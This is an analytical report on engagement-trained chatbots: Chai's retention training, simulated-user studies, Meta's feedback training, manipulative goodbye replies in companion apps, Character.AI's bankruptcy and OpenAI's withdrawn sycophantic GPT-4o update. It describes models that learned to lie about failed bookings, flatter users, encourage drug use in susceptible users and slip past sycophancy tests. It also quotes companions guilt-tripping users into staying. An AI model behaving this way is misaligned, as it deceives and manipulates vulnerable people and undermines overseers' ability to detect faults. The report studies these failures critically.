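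Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and come back, and they treated engagement and entertainment as the critical property of a social chatbot. This is a fair assumption about a novel or a game. But they did not measure whether users were better off, and they reported nothing about users' loneliness, sleep, time with friends or regret at not stopping sooner. They also did not report whether the extra use came from many people enjoying the app a little more or from a few who could not stop using it. The experiments therefore show that Chai deliberately and successfully trained its chatbots for engagement, but not that the chatbots manipulated people.

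### What Chai did next

The 2023 method could only choose among things the chatbot was already likely to write. According to its website, Chai Research began changing the chatbot itself in May 2023, using reinforcement learning "to decrease the probability a chat session ends". By June it had trained a larger reward model on 100 million signals. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai's researchers wrote that retention might not match what they cared about, and added a second measure, the average time each visiting user spent.

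The company credits later training methods with further engagement gains of 20% in March 2024 and 15% in March 2025. In *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT*, Chai Research claimed that its own mix of models produced over 60% more engagement than OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 it started training larger models, which it said was to increase "user revenue and screentime", and it says both rose by 25% the next month. These are Chai's own figures, published partly to attract engineers and investors, but they are good evidence of what it was trying to do.

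Chai says it also protects its users. In the company press release *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), chief executive William Beauchamp said the team was working to delight customers and protect their "long-term wellbeing". He called the version then awaiting Apple's approval the safest yet. The release describes moderating what users create and having staff try to break the safeguards, but nothing that would limit how long people spend on the app. It also reports revenue of over $100 million a year and a team of around 15 people.

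Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, examined Chai's safeguards for July to September 2025. According to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, and took no action when it found users below its minimum age. Chai counted 6.5 trust and safety staff, including contractors and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on that work. That is a large share of a small company, but few people for an app with over a million daily users. Chai later told eSafety that it had started redirecting some harmful prompts and had ended free access in Australia. These failures to protect people at risk don't show that engagement training had put anyone at risk.

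### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used language models as simulated users to test whether such training can produce manipulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The simulated users talked to it and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

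They did this in four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. In the second, a booking tool failed without users knowing, and they gave bad ratings if the chatbot admitted the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they had strong political opinions. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming to have made bookings that had failed, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political views, all without being instructed to.

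At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy simulation so that most users gave harmful encouragement low ratings and a minority rated it highly. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice.

Simple arithmetic shows why. If two of 100 users want encouragement and 98 want good advice, a chatbot that always gives good advice pleases 98, and one that always encourages pleases two. To please all 100, it has to work out which users want which. This was easy in the main experiment because the user descriptions hinted that one kind of user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the other independent. But the result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

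The researchers tried two safeguards, which only partly worked. They first mixed in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

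When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so this is weak evidence of anything like intent. But a company that read a model's explanations could be falsely reassured.

The main weakness is that the researchers designed the users, including which ones would reward bad advice. They also concede that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. They reply that a few people who reward bad advice are enough, which is convincing as an argument that targeting could happen. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training on up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse, so the experiments provide little evidence about what training for thirty-day retention would do.

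In March 2023 the news site *Vice* reported that a man had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai's app. Williams and colleagues thought the chatbot's messages resembled those in their experiments and could have resulted from Chai's engagement training, but this is conjecture. Chai says it released its reward model that same month, so the man may never have used it, although the company had been testing reward models on some users before then.

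### Whether the model can see who is susceptible

In a follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model cannot tell which users want flattery. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the reactions of simulated users. The share of these users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from zero to half. The researchers then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other forum users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

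Before training, the model sided with about 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers barely changed that share, but every extra ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. The share rose almost as much among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as among those who made no request (13 points). The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it sided with both more often.

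When the model could see users' wishes during training, it targeted people much as in the earlier experiments. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation has far more clues to a user's weaknesses than one that sees a single message, so companion apps seem more exposed to targeting than most products. But Zhang and colleagues also used simulated users. They too found that standard sycophancy tests did not detect the change.

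### Training on real users at Meta

Meta has published two papers on training with real users. The first, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes training Meta's assistant partly on predictions of which replies would get a heart emoji. OpenAI similarly used thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. Meta's researchers chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the most heavily trained version got 28% more hearts, though from a low base of one per thousand replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

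The model also developed an unplanned habit of saying goodbye for no reason, because users often put a heart on friendly farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said it at every turn. If anything, this would have shortened conversations. Han and colleagues found the habit by reading the replies. A version trained with a third of the weight on hearts did not repeat its goodbyes at every turn, but 2.0% of its replies still contained "bye". The habit was harmless and easy to notice, but a change that affected only one user in fifty would be harder to notice.

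The second paper is closer to Chai's work. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the stated goal. Most of the reward came from paid annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. To help choose training examples, Meta also used a model that predicted whether the user would write back within ten minutes, which is almost the same signal as Chai's. Seven of eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in the number of days people used the characters and 19.4% in the amount of use per user.

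The exception was a version that scored unusually well on Meta's reward model but overused emojis, and active users spent slightly less time or effort on it, so the team limited how hard it optimized later versions for that score. The team noticed the problem partly because engagement fell. A version that exploited lonely users would probably have raised engagement, and only Meta's separate safety checks could have stopped it. Over the whole project, replies also became more positive and less preachy. Many users would welcome that, but it could mean that the characters objected less when they should have. Nie and colleagues did not report how users fared.

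Training for engagement or approval can therefore produce manipulation that no designer chose. Meta's needless goodbyes confirm that this training can give real products unplanned behaviors, but simulations cannot show how often those behaviors are manipulative, because researchers decide how many simulated users are susceptible and how they react. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models trained to win over simulated audiences, defends the use of simulation partly by citing evidence that language models can imitate particular groups of people. Imitating a group's typical opinions is probably much easier than predicting how a lonely person will respond to months of flattery. A company with real conversations could compare how its chatbot treats vulnerable users before and after training, but neither Chai's paper nor Meta's two papers report this comparison.

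## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

People who talk to companion chatbots sometimes say goodbye before they close the app, as they would to a friend. The chatbot's reply can still persuade them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companies' chatbots respond to these goodbyes. Julian De Freitas teaches marketing at Harvard Business School.

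In records of real conversations, people said goodbye in 23% of those with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a companion app for mental well-being. The share rose as conversations got longer, to more than half among some of the longest. A company that wanted to stop people leaving would therefore have the clearest opportunities with those who had already talked the most.

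### What six apps replied to a goodbye

The researchers then held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out" and saved the reply. Two researchers read the replies and sorted the ones they considered manipulative into six tactics.

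| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
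| Holding the user back | "No, you're not going," after a description of grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the earlier topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies contained more than one tactic. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none.

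Press reports put the overall share of manipulative replies at either 37% or 43%. The 43% figure comes from the abstract of the 2025 paper, but the counts in the paper give 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 from the five apps other than Flourish, or 37.4%. With Flourish included, the share would be 31%. The 43% may be left over from an earlier draft. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announces a talk by De Freitas, gives the share as "over one-third", which fits the lower figure.

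Even the 37% figure depends on what counts as manipulation. The largest category consists of remarks like "You're leaving already?", which many hosts say to departing guests without manipulating them. About a quarter of the five apps' replies used some other tactic.

The choice of characters also matters, because on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers talked to popular characters, and a user who picks a jealous character may want it to beg them to stay. This doesn't explain the result for Replika, which offers each user a single companion. The tactics appeared in nearly a third of its replies.

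### How long people stayed, and why

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for fifteen minutes to Jessie, a chatbot they built to sound like a companion app. Everyone then had to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with a plain farewell or one of five tactics, chosen at random (the researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

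People who got the plain farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds, compared with 98 seconds for those who read that Jessie wanted "to say one more thing". The other four tactics held people for between 42 and 63 seconds. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), a news article about the study, reported that engagement after a goodbye rose as much as fourteenfold. That figure refers to the number of messages, and it is so large because people sent an average of only 0.23 messages after the plain farewell, compared with 3.6 after the hint of something more. An extra 82 seconds is not much, but repeated every evening it would add up to about eight hours a year.

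Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat. The researchers used the ratings in a mediation analysis, which tests whether a reply raised a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly also stayed longer or wrote more. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger explained part of why people sent more messages after each tactic, but not why they stayed longer, probably because angry participants wrote a short retort and left. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the effects.

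Mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because researchers can't randomly assign people to feel curious. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the hint and the plain farewell and gives more direct support. People who got the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for the others, but both groups rated their expected enjoyment of continuing the conversation at around 57. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

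Participants' messages suggest that many were not staying willingly. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one message after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant replied politely. One participant suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST" when Jessie "grabbed" them by the arm.

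The hint looks manipulative by the test of informed choice. The researchers scripted Jessie's line with nothing particular to follow it, and few people would stay if they knew that. But the participants said goodbye because the software told them to after fifteen minutes, and some may have been happy to continue. Real users who have to get up for work might resist the hint more firmly, or less firmly if they have grown attached to the chatbot.

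### Whether the tactics help the company

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app that ended with either a plain reply or one of the five tactics. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table shows their answers alongside the times from the first experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) | Intention to criticise the app (0–100) |
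|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Hinting at something more | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Suggesting it is too soon | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Claiming to be hurt | 42 | 70 | 62 |
| Holding the user back | 63 | 74 | 67 |

Claiming to be hurt looks bad for business, since it kept users in the app for 26 more seconds but raised their intention to quit by 24 points. The hint kept people longest and had no measurable downside, so a company has little commercial reason to remove it. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. According to the HBS AI Institute's announcement, curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they see an intention to manipulate them.

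All these findings come from people reacting to a single message from an app they had never used, and people who say they would quit often don't. Someone who has talked to the same character for a year may find its neediness touching. The experiments also didn't measure whether anyone came back the next day, which matters more to most companies than another minute and a half of conversation. In Chai's own tests, the version that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Longer conversations also cost a chatbot company money, because it pays for the computing behind every reply, and it doesn't earn that money back from a user who never subscribes or sees an advertisement.

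### Sixteen young adults and their companions

Four exchanges are too few to show what happens over a relationship of months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults, nearly all between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Six of the 16 used a general assistant such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and the rest used apps such as Replika, Kindroid and Character.AI. Ten were still in the relationship.

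Chen and Hiniker grouped the chatbots' behaviour into three patterns. The first was building intimacy quickly, by proposing a relationship, agreeing with whatever the user said or insisting that the chatbot was real. The second was making users feel responsible for the chatbot. When one student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did.

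In the third pattern, chatbots overrode what users wanted. Some turned conversations sexual after users had told them to stop, or picked jealous arguments. One woman's companion would get angry and block her. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more. In the most serious case, a woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based it on a mentally ill character from a book she didn't know well.

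Participants also described benefits. One, who was travelling alone, felt less lonely when her companion recommended a real restaurant nearby. Another thought the benefit to his mental health was worth the $40 he paid. When a third told her companion she wanted to go out and talk to people, it agreed that she should and added that it would always be there for her.

Chen and Hiniker's sample of sixteen people can show that a behaviour happens and what it is like to live with, but not how common it is or which apps are worst. They recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and wrote directly to some people who had posted about their relationships. Those people may have had more intense experiences than most, good or bad. The excerpts participants shared reduce the reliance on memory, but participants chose them in response to prompts about key moments, so uneventful exchanges are probably underrepresented.

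Chen and Hiniker acknowledge that the sample is small and that participants selected the excerpts. They still conclude that companies design companions to keep users from leaving, but interviews and chat excerpts cannot establish that.

### Dark patterns in general assistants

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a study for the American nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, covers more than companion apps. It lists 37 dark patterns, drawn from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, that could also occur in chatbots. They include ways of collecting data, misleading users, prolonging use, creating false bonds and selling. The researchers illustrated the patterns with press reports and their own tests of chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's assistant, but did not measure how often they occur.

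Several of the examples resemble the goodbye tactics. ChatGPT and Claude often end a reply with a question or an offer to do more, and ChatGPT has hinted at information it was holding back with lines like "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". OpenAI added a reminder to take a break from ChatGPT, but the button to continue is large and black, while the option to stop is small plain text reading "This was helpful". When the researchers told Meta's assistant that they had a secret and asked it to promise not to tell, it answered "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Meta trains its models on these chats and does not let people opt out.

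Other examples are weaker. Joshi and colleagues count ChatGPT and Claude asking for a room's dimensions after a question about furniture as a dark pattern, though it is hard to recommend furniture without knowing the room's size. They found no evidence for two of the most alarming patterns on their list, that companies target users at vulnerable moments or threaten to delete a companion's memories unless the user pays. They also misreport a figure from the farewell study, writing that 21% of responses implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot. The study found this in 21% of the manipulative replies, which was 8% of all replies from the five apps.

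Michal Luria, one of the three, told Karpas that very few users mistake a chatbot for a person, but that knowing what it is doesn't stop them from responding emotionally. This fits the participants who were polite to Jessie even though they knew they were talking to software.

### Designed tactics and learned behaviour

A chatbot can produce a dark pattern that nobody designed, as Joshi and colleagues also point out. But some of their examples are clearly the company's doing, because only the company decides how a button looks, how many messages are free or what earns a reward. Replika, for instance, rewards users for logging in every day for a week. It also sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user had to pay to open.

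Replies to goodbyes are harder to attribute. De Freitas and colleagues write that they do not know whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, training for engagement or some side effect of training. A model could also have learned it from human writing, since novels often show people begging lovers to stay. Where users write the characters, a character's creator may have asked for a possessive boyfriend. The character that threatened suicide is probably an example, although Character.AI still decided what its characters could say to a user who wanted to leave.

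The mix of tactics suggests that companies did not choose all of them through testing. A company that had run the experiments above would have its app use the hint often and almost never claim to be hurt, but the apps claimed to be hurt more often than they used the hint. Chai, which trained its chatbots to keep conversations going, used the tactics less than the other four companies. Training for engagement may still have encouraged the tactics, but it cannot fully explain them.

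Flourish shows that a company can avoid the tactics. It is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, and at the time of the study it sold no premium extras. De Freitas and colleagues take the absence of the tactics in Flourish as a sign that an app's purpose shapes its replies. That is plausible, but a single app could differ from the others in many ways, including the model it runs on. Companies could help settle this by publishing their system prompts.

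Replika told *Wired* in 2025 that it designs its companion to let people log off easily and even to encourage breaks. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study. Replika's reply is hard to reconcile with the 31% in the audit, though the company may have been describing its instructions to the chatbot, which the chatbot may not always follow. The audit has been public since August 2025, and any of the five companies could repeat it cheaply.

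### Companions and loneliness

Companion chatbots can also make people feel less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a set of experiments by De Freitas and a slightly different group in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In one experiment, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for fifteen minutes a day for a week, and it reduced their loneliness throughout. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

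A week is too short to show what happens to someone who uses a companion for hours a day over many months. But random assignment makes this better evidence of a benefit than the testimonials companies publish. The result also counts against any claim that companions only exploit lonely people.

People in the study benefited even though the researchers ended each daily conversation after fifteen minutes, which gave the chatbot no chance to keep them longer. This result also weakens one possible defence of the goodbye tactics, that a companion has to be a little clingy to be comforting. De Freitas told Karpas that companies could, at least in theory, offer companions with the benefits and without the harms.

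### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI had millions of users, many of them teenagers, and some formed close attachments to its characters. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion, and it received $2.7 billion from Google in 2024. But on 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company deal with its debts, and possibly sell its assets, under a court's supervision. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company told users and creditors that it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets.

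Dupré (2026) covered the sale for the news site *Futurism* in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. In a later *Futurism* article, Dupré (2026) reported that, according to bankruptcy documents, Character.AI did not earn enough to cover the cost of running its platform. It also had large legal bills because families had sued it, blaming its chatbots for teenagers' suicides and self-harm. The company never found a way to make enough money from its unusually high engagement.

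The company announced the result of an auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

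Smirks and Pangs was less than three weeks old. Dupré reported that Character.AI tried to keep its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge required the name.

The users' data go with the app, including locations, risk scores and logs of what people told their characters. State attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million belonging to minors. Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, but this can only protect children the company has identified as minors.

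Some users may have believed that nobody else would see their chats. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a message from a chatbot that posed as a therapist when two consumer groups tested Character.AI: "anything you share here stays just between you and me". The company probably didn't write that line, but its service displayed it.

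The company argues that its privacy policy already allows the transfer. In October, 39 states, Washington, D.C., and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint an ombudsman to advise on users' privacy. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not insist. The states also set nine conditions for handling the data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract for bidders includes none of them.

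By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale. Jones wanted the court to pause it until someone had established whether Character.AI had a legal right to collect the data and train its models on it. Colin Adams, the chief executive, said the new owner was committed to keeping users safe. In early December the sale still needed the court's approval.

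## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Companion apps sell attachment openly, but many people used ChatGPT as a better search engine and were not seeking a friend. OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a fuller account in *The New York Times*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

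### How OpenAI began to measure return visits

Before ChatGPT, people at OpenAI cared mainly about how impressive their demonstrations were. Nick Turley, who had worked at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart, joined in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial, and that some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

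By April 2025, Turley was overseeing the updates to GPT-4o, and the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the *Times* that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Bing's engineers reasoned the same way when they adopted sessions per user as a metric. But people may also come back to a chatbot because it praises them, and return rates include those visits too.

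According to a *Wall Street Journal* article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in February 2026, OpenAI researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used the users' choices to train updates to GPT-4o. People involved in the training said colleagues credited the model with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

### The version called HH

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. A version that staff called HH won clearly. People preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

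The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to the candidate, HH, to see how it felt to use. The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, and they set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway. It explained afterwards that the alternative was to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers".

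Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting tests overrule the vibe check. The tone team worried that HH pleased people too much, and OpenAI set that worry aside because the test showed that people liked HH. That result could not settle whether HH was too pleasing. Overruling experts is often sensible in other cases, since the Bing staff who ignored the idea for longer headlines were experts too.

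### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon began posting ChatGPT's replies. When one user asked mockingly about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at American agencies, includes examples that are more worrying. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

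Many people had liked HH in the A/B test, so the public reaction surprised OpenAI. The reactions may have differed partly because people in the test saw only their own conversations. A user may believe ChatGPT when it calls their business plan brilliant, but not after seeing a dozen screenshots of it saying the same about other plans. The people who complained were also OpenAI's most vocal users, and others may have kept enjoying the compliments.

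By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users, as Fortune reported. The magazine also pointed out that the update broke OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Under the spec then in force, ChatGPT was supposed to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

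The version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had effectively admitted this when he wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG therefore became the default model again for hundreds of millions of people.

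### How a thumbs-up became a reward

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave the technical details on 2 May. For the April update, engineers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. They combined it with other changes, including ones meant to improve the model's memory of users and give it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

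For example, suppose Nadia tells ChatGPT that she plans to put her savings into a shop selling only left-handed scissors, and asks for its opinion. The model writes a candid reply advising her to find out first how many people nearby would buy them, and a flattering one telling her that she sees opportunities nobody else does. A primary signal for correctness and helpfulness scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A second signal, which predicts whether she will press thumbs-up, scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

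| Weight on thumbs-up signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The flattering reply wins once the weight on approval passes one third. If two teams each add 20 percentage points to that weight and test their changes separately, each sees the candid reply still win and approves its own change. With both changes in place, the flattering reply wins. Training then makes flattering replies more likely, and after enough examples the model flatters people in general, including those who would have preferred candour.

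The real system was more complicated, and OpenAI has not published the system's signals or their weights. Some changes in the April update did not alter the rewards. OpenAI had seen user memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, also blamed the system prompt used at launch, according to Georgetown Law. OpenAI did not list the prompt among the causes in its 2 May post.

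Thumbs data can still be useful. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and in Chai's tests, avoiding badly rated replies helped more than seeking well-rated ones. But Nadia might press thumbs-down because she doesn't want to hear about the size of the market. Her rating records how she feels when she reads the reply, which may be long before she learns whether the advice was good.

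OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This will not necessarily catch flattery, because users in the A/B test had already come back to HH more often. It would help if people tired of flattery within a few weeks.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the *Times* agree on most of the story. Both say that HH did well in tests, that some experienced staff had doubts, that OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and that the training relied too heavily on what users liked. Only OpenAI describes a loss of balance between reward signals and says that memory may have played a part.

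Only the *Times* reports that HH brought people back more often, citing four unnamed employees. OpenAI wrote only that users "liked" the model, but it listed "usage patterns" among the things it compares in A/B tests, so the employees' claim fits the company's description of its own procedure. The claim also fits what an unnamed person who worked on the model told Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*: that training on user feedback had given daily use a "'wow' bump". These accounts may share sources, so they may not be independent.

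The accounts differ most sharply on whether anyone warned of sycophancy before the release. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three unnamed employees told the *Times* about the Slack channel, which dealt with sycophancy specifically. Both accounts could be true if the people in the channel never raised the matter formally with those who approved the release. The messages would settle the question, which matters because releasing HH after a specific warning would be a worse decision than releasing it after hearing only that the tone was odd.

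OpenAI also told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced responses". This was probably true compared with HH, the withdrawn update, but OpenAI did not mention that GG, the restored version, had a milder form of the same fault. Altman had said as much on X, so this criticism does not depend on anonymous sources.

The sources for this account have their own interests. OpenAI was defending its reputation, and some of the employees who spoke to the *Times* had the company's approval. Others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, so readers cannot tell whether they also had grievances. The *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the *Journal*'s owner has a licensing deal with the company. But the newspapers' reporting and OpenAI's own admissions agree closely on the main points.

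### Fifty crises and what they can show

HH was in use for less than a week, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe problems that began earlier and lasted through the summer. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The company had no system for finding such conversations. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

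The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to alert national security agencies. The reporters also described the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI.

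These conversations are good evidence of what ChatGPT said to people in trouble, and some of its replies were plainly dangerous. The number of reported cases cannot be used to calculate a rate, because reporters find only some cases and nobody knows how many they missed. It also does not show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by autumn 2025. If one adult in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year (an invented figure), 80,000 people in a group that size would have one even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would be using ChatGPT at the time, and it might worsen their episodes, shorten them or do neither.

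The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says that most involve GPT-4o. The model may have been unusually harmful, but it was also the one most ChatGPT users had for much of the period, so it would probably account for many cases even if it were no worse than others. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how many people used each model and for how long.

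### OpenAI's estimates of affected users

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 800 million weekly users, these come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

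OpenAI warned that small errors matter a great deal when a sign is so rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. Software that detects 80% of them flags 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, the total rises by 300 to 700, or 0.07% of users. More than four in ten of the flagged users would be false alarms, and the software would have missed 100 real cases. OpenAI did not give the error rates behind its own estimate.

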